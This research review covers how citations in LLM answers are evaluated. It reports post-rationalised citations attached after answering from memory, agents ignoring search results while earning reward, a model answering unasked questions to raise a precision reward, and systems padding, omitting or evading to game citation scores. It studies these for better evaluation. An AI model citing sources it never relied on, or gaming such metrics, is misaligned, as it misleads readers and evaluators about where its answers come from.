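OpenBioRQ (June 2026) examines citations in biomedicine, where it is easy to test whether a source exists. Papers have a PubMed number and clinical trials have a registration number, so a program can look each one up. Jeong collected 4,863 of these identifiers from answers by three open-weight models that could search ten biomedical databases. At first the program counted temporary refusals from the databases as missing records, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. The corrected count was only about 35 nonexistent identifiers, or 0.7%.

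Two LLM judges then compared the real records with the claims, and their verdicts differed by model.

| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations | Unsupported, GLM-5.1 as judge | Unsupported, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

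The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the real citations. Weighting the models equally would make the first judge's rate about 30%, but it would also give GLM-5.1's 97 citations a lot of influence. The judges ranked the three models in the same order. In a preliminary check, human readers without medical expertise rejected fewer citations than the judges did, so the rates could be too high.

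Jeong calls these unsupported citations "wrong-paper" citations, and some of them point to papers on unrelated topics. One model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the PubMed ID it gave belonged to an eye study. A relevance check would catch this error, but it would be less likely to catch a citation to a paper on the same treatment in a different group of patients. The published rates do not separate the two kinds of error.

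The citations rated as partial support probably include more on-topic failures. The first judge rated 46.7% of all citations as partial support and only 37.4% as full support. Jeong had 25 of the second judge's partial cases judged again under a stricter rule, which counted the wrong patient group or the opposite result as no support, and ten failed. If the same share of all the second judge's partial cases failed, its failure rate would rise from about 11% to roughly 25%. A study can therefore report a much better score from the same citations by counting partial support as a pass.

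The benchmark's own reference answers had the same problem more often. A language model wrote them, and although nearly all of the PubMed IDs they cited existed, about 74% of the citations Jeong checked did not support their claims. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background for writing the marking criteria and did not treat their citations as correct.

### What the surface scores predict

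A low relevance score means citation precision is also low, because an off-topic page can't support a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro's relevance was 80.7%, so its precision could not have been higher than that. Low link validity is harder to interpret, because an address that never existed can't support a claim, but a paywalled page may still contain the evidence.

High scores for link validity and relevance make strong support possible but do not guarantee it. Across the 11 proprietary models that Onweller and colleagues tested, support has a correlation of about 0.26 with link validity and about 0.58 with relevance. Models with more relevant citations thus tended to have better-supported claims, but with only 11 models, the true correlation between relevance and support could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.88. Even a correlation of 0.88 would not help much in choosing between two models that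 both score above 90% on relevance. The two scores are also unreliable signs of whether a system has gotten worse. In the search experiment, GPT-5.4's support fell by 62 points while its link validity and relevance hardly moved.

A score for the whole answer can also miss citations that don't support their claims. Among 879 answers with citations, Jeong found that those with such a citation were about as likely as the others to pass a test of whether they rested on real evidence. Of the answers that passed despite having one, 73% also had a citation that did support its claim, and one good source may be enough to pass such a test.

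An evaluator has to read some of the cited pages to know whether a system's citations support its claims. Checking a random sample of 100 citations against the full text would estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points, as long as the sample draws on many different answers. Testing whether the links work for 10,000 more citations would not reduce that margin of error.

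## Citations added after the answer is decided

A cited page can fully support a claim without having contributed to the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" from its training, then picks a search result that names Berlin as the capital and cites it. The link loads, the page is on the right subject, and it supports the claim. The answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had read the page first.

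*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to separate two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the page supports the claim. A correct citation is also faithful if the system had retrieved the page and the page influenced what the model wrote. The paper calls the Berlin case post-rationalisation, because the model answers from memory and then looks for a page to match. If it matches only the word "Berlin", it may cite a page about the city's nightlife, and a support check will catch the error. If the page happens to support the remembered answer, nothing in the finished text shows that the citation was added afterwards.

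Some systems are designed to write a complete answer and then search for pages that support it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* found this design in 18% of the surveyed approaches that draw on outside evidence. The usual metrics don't penalise it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared it with citing while writing, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On ALCE, the best-developed method for citing afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart for citing during writing found 37%. Across all the datasets, human annotators judged every claim adequately supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, but none of their metrics measures faithfulness.

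### When the difference matters

A reader who only wants to check a fact may have no reason to care whether the model read the cited page before or after answering. A page showing that Berlin is the capital of Germany supports the claim either way. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the output. Their contributive sources are training documents, but the distinction also applies to web pages. A lawyer needs corroborative sources to check that a generated document follows local law, and contributive ones to find out which earlier documents the model borrowed its concepts from. Adding a supporting page to a fact the model remembered provides a corroborative source, so it isn't gaming unless someone presents the page as the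 origin of the answer.

Whether a model reads its sources before or after deciding its answer matters more when the sources disagree. A model may have learned an outdated dose for a drug in training, and its search may return four pages with the new dose and one with the old. If the model bases its answer on the pages, it will probably give the new dose. If it only looks for a page that matches the dose it learned, it will cite the one with the old dose, and a support check will pass the citation. The reader sees a medical source and reasonably assumes the model weighed the evidence.

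Faithfulness also matters to anyone trying to fix a wrong answer, because correcting the cited page or removing it from the search index will not help if the error came from the model's memory.

### Planting words in the wrong page

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it 1,444 real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase from the answer, added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well as the two it had cited before.

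They counted only the cases where the new answer repeated the phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases counted | Planted passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| From a search for a different question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is how often Command-R+ cited a doctored passage in the condition with the highest rate, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add a doctored one without dropping the good ones, as it did in the Carl Weathers example.

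Wallat and colleagues gave the model each doctored passage alone to check that the passages didn't contain enough information to answer from. The model reproduced the phrase in 14–21% of cases. With the passages it had originally cited, it did so in only about 30–40%, which shows how much its answers vary when the context changes.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version of the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between the real source and the doctored one. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot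 summary.

When the words were planted in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, this happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The paper rounds the Wikipedia results to one citation in seven, but the three sets together give about 13%, or one in eight. The rate evidently depends on the material as well as the model.

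Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the planted words. It did not change the results above, but it showed that another version of the test could mislead. In that version, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere and counted any citation of that passage. The model cited it in 79–90% of cases. Without the planted words, the model cited it every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the model cited.

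Both experiments show that some citations follow matching words. They don't show that the answers came from memory, since the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the passage contains the words of the claim after the planting, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it simply by following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

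van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a document that answered it and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, to see which signals made the model more or less likely to add a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that answering and citing can run partly in parallel. When the researchers amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had been leaving out, with almost no effect on its answers. The study covers one small model and mostly single-fact questions, so larger models may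 work differently.

### Answers without a search

Checking search logs is an easier way to look for unfaithful citations. If a system never retrieved a page during the conversation, it can't have taken the answer from that page. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers from 11 search-enabled models, all now old. The answers were collected in March and April 2025 on LMArena, where users compare two models' answers to the same question.

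| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| No page visits in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| No citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The Gemini column covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Some questions concerned games or creative writing and may not have needed a search, so an answer without one isn't necessarily a failure. But a user who has switched on search may assume the answer comes from the web.

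The study can't show how often the models added citations to answers they had written without searching. Strauss and colleagues counted a citation only if its address appeared in the log, so an answer with an empty log counts as uncited even if it contains links. The closest evidence is that 7% of the addresses GPT-4o cited were missing from its logs. The model may have supplied those addresses from memory, or OpenAI may have left its visits to those pages out of the log.

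Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI filtered its logs, because GPT-4o's list of visited pages matched its list of cited pages almost exactly. If a vendor logs only the pages that the answer cites, every citation appears to come from the search, and nobody outside can see which pages the model read but did not cite. Even a complete log shows only that the system retrieved a page, which the model could have ignored while writing and cited afterwards.

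A more recent study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compares the claims in answers with everything the search returned. The researchers collected conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also gave 1,000 prompts to GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. They split the answers into claims and looked for support first in the citation right after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results the answer did not cite.

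Depending on the system and the setting, 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Uncited search results supported another 14–53% on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Nothing in the search results or citations supported upwards of 15–20% of claims, which may have come from the model's memory. An LLM judge with web search rated the accuracy of the claims from 1 to 5. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, those supported only by uncited results 3.33, and unsupported claims 2.84. Unsupported claims also scored lowest on the other three platforms, though the uncertainty range for Claude was wide.

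These figures measure support, so they don't show where the model got its claims. A fact the model could have stated without searching counts as supported if a cited page happens to contain it, and some of the claims that match an uncited page may not have come from that page. The low accuracy of the unsupported claims is more useful to readers, because it gives them a reason to distrust a statement for which the search found no evidence, wherever the model got it.

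### Searches made for show

Many search agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that already knows the answer can ignore its search results without losing any reward. Khan and Bhuyan's comparison fits this account. Three agents that learned to search from rewards for correct answers, all starting from the same Qwen model, were no more faithful in the planting test than the original. One was 3 points worse on the web-based questions. The experiment could probably have detected a change of 7 points, but the researchers supplied the passages and turned off the agents' own searching, so it didn't test the agents under the conditions they were trained in.

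Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this behaviour tool-call hacking. They define it as an agent earning a high reward through properly formatted tool calls and correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return. To detect it, they check whether the agent falls back on one tool regardless of the question, and whether its reasoning and answers stay the same after meaningful changes to the search results.

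They found the first sign in DeepResearcher+, their version of an earlier agent, trained with extra tools and the usual rewards. It made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens pages and reads them in more depth. This preference doesn't prove that the searches were for show, since search snippets may be enough for many simple questions.

In a second, more direct demonstration, the researchers replaced everything a tool returned with the single word "content". The earlier agent, DeepResearcher, continued as though it had found the information it needed. Ma and colleagues describe this as typical of its behaviour, but they don't report how often it happened.

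Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, makes the agent commit itself after every tool call. It must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the passages it relies on. The total reward is the average of three parts:

- The citation reward is +1 for a step in which the statement has the right format, the identifiers exist, and the agent lists passages only when it calls the results helpful. Otherwise it is −1. The agent receives the average over its steps.
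- The evidence reward comes from altering the results of one step. If the agent called them helpful, a program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic, and the reward is the drop in the probability of a "yes". If the agent called them unhelpful, the program inserts a made-up passage that seems relevant, and the reward is the rise in that probability.
- The answer reward combines a judge's score for how well the cited passages support the answer with a score for whether the answer is correct. Support counts for more early in training, and correctness takes over as the agent improves.

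An agent with badly formatted output gets −1 overall. If an agent gives a probability of 0.9 that the real passages are helpful, and 0.3 after the program replaces them, its evidence reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the probability stays at 0.9, the evidence reward is zero.

The evidence reward therefore tests the agent's verdict on the results, not whether its final answer changes. Because the replacement text is off topic, an agent could earn this reward by recognising whether a passage is about the right subject, and still answer from memory. A harder test would replace the passage with one on the same subject that lacks the needed fact.

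Proof-of-Use improved accuracy. On seven sets of questions, an LLM judge scored the trained agent 4 to 11 points higher than DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, it scored 78.0 against 67.4. When an irrelevant tool was added for a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Some of the advantage may come from the agent's initial training on worked examples written by GPT-5 rather than from the rewards. Ma and colleagues describe no such training for DeepResearcher+.

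Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether an agent uses its evidence. The paper's results cover correct answers and the choice of tools, but not how often each agent changes its answer when the evidence changes. Measuring this for both agents would show much more directly whether the training made their answers depend more on their searches.

### What a perturbation test can show

A perturbation test changes the evidence on a page and runs the model again. If the answer changes to match, and stays the same when the page is unaltered, it very probably depended on that page. Support checks and search logs can't establish this dependence.

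The test needs at least one extra run for each page it examines, and the runs must be comparable. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which measures how individual documents affect a search agent, turned off random sampling and used identical hardware throughout. Even with these controls, a language model's output can vary between runs. Proof-of-Use needs less computation because it alters a single step in each attempt and reuses everything computed up to that point. The main obstacle to testing commercial chatbots is that an outsider usually can't change the pages they retrieve.

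The choice of replacement affects the result too. *IG-Search* (2026) trained an agent with a reward based on how much its search results helped compared with a substitute. Average accuracy was 0.430 when the substitute was random documents, 0.414 when it was the lowest-ranked results for the same query, and 0.403 when it was nothing. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that rewriting whole passages may change the sentence structure or the position of the evidence as well as the fact under test.

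An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret, but some tests count it as a failure. *FIDES* (2026), for instance, replaces a fact in a passage with a false one and treats reverting to the remembered answer as unfaithful. That makes sense when the task is to report what a document contains, but someone asking a factual question usually wants the truth.

*Search From the Start* (2026) tests whether a passage that puts Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 makes a model favour that year over the correct one, 1879. Suppose the model's memory gives odds of 99 to 1 for 1879, and it treats the passage as ten times more likely to appear if 1889 is right. The odds become 99 to 10, which still leaves 1879 about 91% likely. The model has taken the passage into account and is right to keep its answer. If the odds started even, as they might for an obscure person, an equally strong passage should change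 the model's answer.

Training a model to follow its evidence more closely can make it easier to mislead. The model in *Search From the Start* followed supplied evidence more than its comparison model did, especially when the evidence was false. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes models that answered correctly from memory but incorrectly once they could search. It treats a low rate of such reversals as a sign that a model can recognize and disregard poor search results.

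An answer may also stay the same after the tester alters one page because another page contains the same fact, even if the model read both and relied on them. To rule this out, the tester has to alter every retrieved page that contains the fact, or use facts that the model could not have learned in training.

If a tester changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" on the page that the model cited for the capital of Germany, it helps to watch the model's citation as well as its answer.

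| Answer after the change | Citation after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bonn | The altered page | The model relied on the page |
| Berlin | None, or another page that supports Berlin | The model rejected the altered page, using memory or other evidence |
| Berlin | The altered page | The model attached the page without checking what it states |

Only the last result clearly shows a bad citation, and once the page has changed, an ordinary support check would catch it too. A careful person would produce the middle result.

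Wallat and colleagues propose that a model that answers from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Readers could then see which statements they still need to check. But citation recall scores a claim marked "model memory" as zero, the same as a claim with no source, so a model scores higher if it finds a page that matches its answer and cites it as though the answer came from there.

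## Raising the score by saying less or citing more

Citation precision and recall are both ratios, so a system can raise either one by changing what the evaluator counts. A claim marked "model memory" lowers recall, so a system can score higher by leaving the claim out. If an answer has adequate sources for seven of its ten claims, deleting the other three raises recall from 70% to 100% without telling the reader anything new.

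### How each ratio moves

Suppose someone asks what it would cost to repair the Harrow Bridge, and the system retrieves ten pages. An ordinary answer makes ten claims with one citation each, and seven of the citations support their claims. The system could instead make only its two highest-confidence claims. It could cite all ten pages for each of the original ten claims, which would give nine of them one supporting page each. Or it could copy five sentences from a page on the bridge's history and cite that page after each one, even though only one sentence concerns repairs.

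| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Supported claims that answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 7/10 | 7/10 | 70% | 7 |
| Two safe claims | 2/2 | 2/2 | 100% | 2 |
| Every page cited for every claim | 9/100 | 9/10 | 16% | 9 |
| Copied passage | 5/5 | 5/5 | 100% | 1 |

The two least useful answers get perfect scores. Recall divides by the number of claims the answer makes, so despite its name, it doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out information.

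Citing every page is an extreme case of citation padding, which means adding citations that give a claim no further support in order to raise a score. It raises the score only when the evaluator looks at recall alone. A milder version can score well on both recall and precision. News sites often carry the same agency story word for word, and ALCE counts a redundant citation as precise if the page fully supports the statement by itself. A system can cite three copies of one story and keep its precision at 100%. Du and colleagues' count of effective citations would triple, because their judge merges duplicates only when the page is the same. ALCE limits this padding by allowing at most three citations per statement, and Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, penalise redundant citations during training.

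Declining to answer also changes the denominator when accuracy is measured only on attempted questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,884 questions chosen to need a web search. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 88.2% of the questions it attempted, and Gemini 3 Pro 87.6%. But Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only 4.4%, so Gemini 3 Pro led over all the questions, by 83.8% to 73.2%. The choice of denominator can therefore reverse a ranking, though these figures don't show gaming, because abstention is often the right choice.

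### ALCE's copying tests

In 2023, Gao and colleagues checked whether a system could game their metrics by copying. They used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several short answers. One trivial system returned the top search result, a 100-word Wikipedia passage, and cited it. Another returned only the passage's first two sentences.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness | Fluency |
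|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.6% | 72.5% | 40.4% | 66.6 |
| Whole passage | 99.4% | 99.4% | 35.1% | 20.8 |
| First two sentences | 98.7% | 98.7% | 18.9% | 67.2 |

(ChatGPT's precision comes from the paper's main results. The appendix that describes the copying tests gives it as 63.0%.)

Correctness is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. Fluency is a statistical comparison with text that people wrote. The benchmark needed both measures because the whole passage contained nearly as many right answers as ChatGPT's response and stood out only by its low fluency score. The two sentences read normally but scored low on correctness.

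The fluency check is the weaker of the two. It is sensitive to length and style, and Gao and colleagues attribute the passage's low score to its unnatural length, since human answers to these questions average 65 words. A system that copied four sentences, or lightly reworded the passage, might keep most of the right answers and still sound natural, but Gao and colleagues did not test such intermediate cases.

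A measure used alongside a citation score must also check what the answer says. On questions from a Reddit forum, copying the top passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and ChatGPT scored 20.6. Gao and colleagues also split each human answer into three main points and counted how many of them the response made. Copying scored 3.0% on this measure and ChatGPT scored 12.0%.

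However, choosing answers by citation score does not always make them worse. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness and average length hardly changed. All four answers were ordinary attempts at the question, so there were no copied or evasive ones to choose.

### Setting a target number of facts

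LongFact, a 2024 benchmark of long factual answers, deals with short answers by setting a target of K supported facts. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then:

- Precision = S ÷ T
- Recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2S ÷ (T + K) as long as S is no more than K

With K at 64, the answer with two safe claims would score 4/66, or 6%, instead of 100%. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that also describes LongFact's results, reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, which implies roughly 39 supported facts per answer.

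The choice of K greatly affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, scored 95.0% with K at 64 and 66.4% with K at 178. With a single K, every question is also scored against the same number of facts, although some need five and others a hundred. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to a similar constant in a later method, VeriScore, and report the number of supported claims instead. But that number has no upper limit, so padding an answer with easy facts would keep raising it.

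A model can also raise its F1@K score by guessing. Suppose K is 64 and an answer has 20 claims, all supported. Its score is 40/84, or 48%. If the model adds ten guesses and four are supported, the score rises to 48/94, or 51%, although precision drops from 100% to 80%. Until the answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. A claim that is more likely to be supported than not therefore always raises the expected score, regardless of how much an error would matter to the reader.

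### Rejecting evasive answers

FACTS Grounding, another part of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and a request that it must answer from the document alone. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, which gives short answers an even greater advantage. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes about 90% of the time and one with fifty passes about 36%.

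The benchmark therefore has an eligibility test. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in the December 2025 version, decide whether the response adequately addresses the request. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate. In one example, the user asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response, that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is true but gives no reasons.

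The test made little difference in the first version of the benchmark, which used three older judges (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It lowered nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. Either few responses were evasive, or the judges missed many that were.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses that people had already labelled. The judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the ineligible ones. (The paper doesn't define the error rates, but on the opposite reading the judges would have rejected most of the acceptable responses.) Since a response was disqualified only if all three judges rejected it, at least 81% of the ineligible ones would have got through. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst responses and keep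 the benchmark about grounding. *Thomson* still describes this rule in August 2026, with any one judge able to approve a response. The newer judges may be better at spotting evasion, but Cheng and colleagues give no error rates for them on this task.

Even with perfect judges, the safest strategy would be to write the shortest answer that passes, because eligibility is pass or fail. In the first version, Jacovi and colleagues gave the judges the request but not the document, because the judges did better that way. Without the document, a judge can recognise a vague answer but can't tell when a specific one leaves out half of what the document contains.

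Checking answers against a list of essential facts closes more of this gap. Cheng and colleagues do this in FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images. People wrote the list for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions in 65.1% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 58.8%. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions in 57.3% and covered the essential facts in 68.4%. Because the main score requires both, doing well on one doesn't make up for doing badly on the other. But someone has to write a list for every question, and when Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with people, they set the pass mark for coverage at half the facts, so an answer could still pass while omitting the other half, including facts that were awkward for it.

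### Checking a fixed number of claims

Fan and colleagues check five randomly chosen claims from each response in HalluHard. They argue that this reduces the advantage of short, uninformative answers. It does stop long responses from dominating the average, and it keeps costs down by limiting their judge to at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

Scoring a random sample of five claims doesn't remove the advantage of short answers, because the sample has the same expected precision as the full answer. If 40 of an answer's 50 claims are supported, its expected score is still 80%, while an answer that makes only five easily supported claims gets 100%. The evaluator could reduce this advantage by always dividing the number of supported claims by five, so that missing claims count as failures. A model would then need at least five claims for a full score, but would have no reason to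 make a sixth.

HalluHard shows no sign that the models it tested gained from saying less. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 1,184 checkable claims at low reasoning effort and 1,454 at high effort, with similar hallucination rates of 46.2% and 44.8%. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was highest at the setting where it made the fewest claims.

Leaving out citations also shrinks the denominator. HalluHard's claim extractor skips expressions of doubt and claims without citations, so a response with five well-sourced claims and twenty uncited false ones would be judged only on the five. Its citation recall would be low, however, because most of its claims have no citation.

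### Filtering out trivial and repeated claims

A system can also raise precision by adding easy claims. If seven of an answer's ten claims are supported, its precision is 70%. Adding ten claims that nobody would dispute, such as that bridges carry traffic, raises precision to 17/20, or 85%. Repeating one of the original answer's supported claims five more times instead raises it to 12/15, or 80%.

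Merging duplicates, as Du and colleagues do, keeps a repeated claim from counting more than once if the judge recognises it when reworded. But a model can still split one fact into several claims. "The council approved a £2 million repair in March" can become three claims, about the approval, the price and the month, and all three count.

Trivial claims are harder to filter out. Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, introduced a factuality ranking in 2026 that extracts only objective, unambiguous claims that someone could check on the web. It excludes the opinion that a president is doing a good job but accepts a statement of the president's age. Obvious or irrelevant facts can pass the same filter. The ranking measures whether claims are true, not whether citations support them, but a citation metric that used this filter would also let such facts through.

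Arena also never penalises a response for making no claims. In the factuality part of the comparison, a model that makes no checkable claims ties with an opponent whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false. If factuality had a weight of 100%, a model that never made a checkable claim could not lose. By default the weight is only 25%, and Arena relies on users to vote against uninformative answers.

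### What happens when models train on precision

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against Google search results. The model answered from memory without citations, but the reward had the same denominator problem as citation precision.

In early experiments, the model learned to give detailed answers to questions it had not been asked. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered to say more about immigration law and listed many correct facts about it.

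The reward that Chen and colleagues designed in response is:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An LLM judge assesses relevance and quality by comparing the answer with one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

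The table gives averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
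| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second row shows the loss of detail. After learning to imitate its most precise answers, the model made a quarter fewer supported claims. Chen and colleagues also describe much shorter answers as a result of rewarding precision alone, but the precision-only model in this table made more supported claims than the original, although it got worse at answering the question. The "+ 1" in the reward, which is there to avoid dividing by zero, may have protected the level of detail, because it gives one correct claim a reward of only 1/2 and fifty correct claims a reward of 50/51.

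Adding the reward for detail raised the model's scores on both factual measures, but GPT-4o rated its answers lower. Chen and colleagues found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance instead fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. They chose that version, which has no separate reward for detail, as their main model.

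The weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer makes 10 correct, relevant claims and beats the reference answer, while another makes 50 correct claims on the wrong subject and loses to it. With both weights at their lower non-zero values (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1), the relevant answer scores 1.03 and the irrelevant one 1.02. With λ at 0.1, they score 1.25 and 1.37. That fits the last row of the table, where the preference rate falls below 50% again.

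The results come from one small model, and no human evaluators checked them. But Chen and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one judge's quirks.

### Pages the evaluator cannot read

Pages that fail to load can also shrink the denominator. HalluHard instructs its legal judge to treat a blocked page, a timeout or a 404 error as a technical problem and record no hallucination. The published hallucination rate covers only verifiable claims, so it presumably excludes these cases. A 404 error should be treated differently from a blocked page, because a made-up address also returns a 404.

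Suppose two systems each make 100 citations. The evaluator can read all of system A's cited pages, and 70 support the claims they are cited for. It can read only 60 of system B's, and 48 of those support their claims.

| Treatment of unreadable pages | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 70% supported | 80% supported |
| Count them as failures | 70% supported | 48% supported |
| Report them separately | 70% supported, 30% unsupported | 48% supported, 12% unsupported, 40% unread |

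Dropping the unread pages puts B ahead, but it also means that an unreadable source can never lower the score. If B replaced its 12 unsupported citations with citations to sites that block automated visitors, its score would rise from 80% to 100%. A model trained on this score could come to cite such sites more often, even if its training included no instruction to hide weak evidence.

Counting unread pages as failures removes that advantage, but it also lowers a system's score for citing a paywalled journal that contains the evidence. It favours citing pages that are easy to open, whether or not they are the best sources. The score also depends on the evaluator's software, as it did for GPT-5.1's Reddit links.

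Reporting them separately is the most honest of the three, because it shows that B's true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88% and that we can't tell from the data which system is better. Seo and colleagues, for example, leave unread pages out of their failure rates but publish how many there were. The drawback is that a leaderboard or a training reward needs a single number.

An evaluator can estimate how many unread pages support their claims by having a person open a random sample of them. If 12 of 20 sampled pages from system B supported their claims, the estimate for all 40 would be 24, and B's overall rate would be about 72%. Because the sample is so small, that rate could be several points too high or too low, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether A or B did better. Addresses that don't exist can count as failures.

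## What models do when citations are required

Evaluators can set a minimum evidence requirement, under which an answer counts only if it cites a certain number or kind of sources. This prevents a system from gaining by leaving out citations, and it helps when the model has good sources but would otherwise not cite them. A model with no good sources can decline to answer, search again, or cite something that passes for a source, which is enough to satisfy a rule that only counts sources.

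### Five kinds of requirement

| Requirement | Purpose | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Cite your sources | Give the reader something to check | Attach any page on the subject, or invent a reference |
| Cite at least a set number of sources | Keep the answer from resting on one page | Add weak sources, or copies of the same story |
| Cite a source for every sentence | Leave no claim without evidence | Repeat one citation throughout |
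| Cite two independent sources per claim | Catch an error in either source | Cite two sites that took the fact from the same press release |
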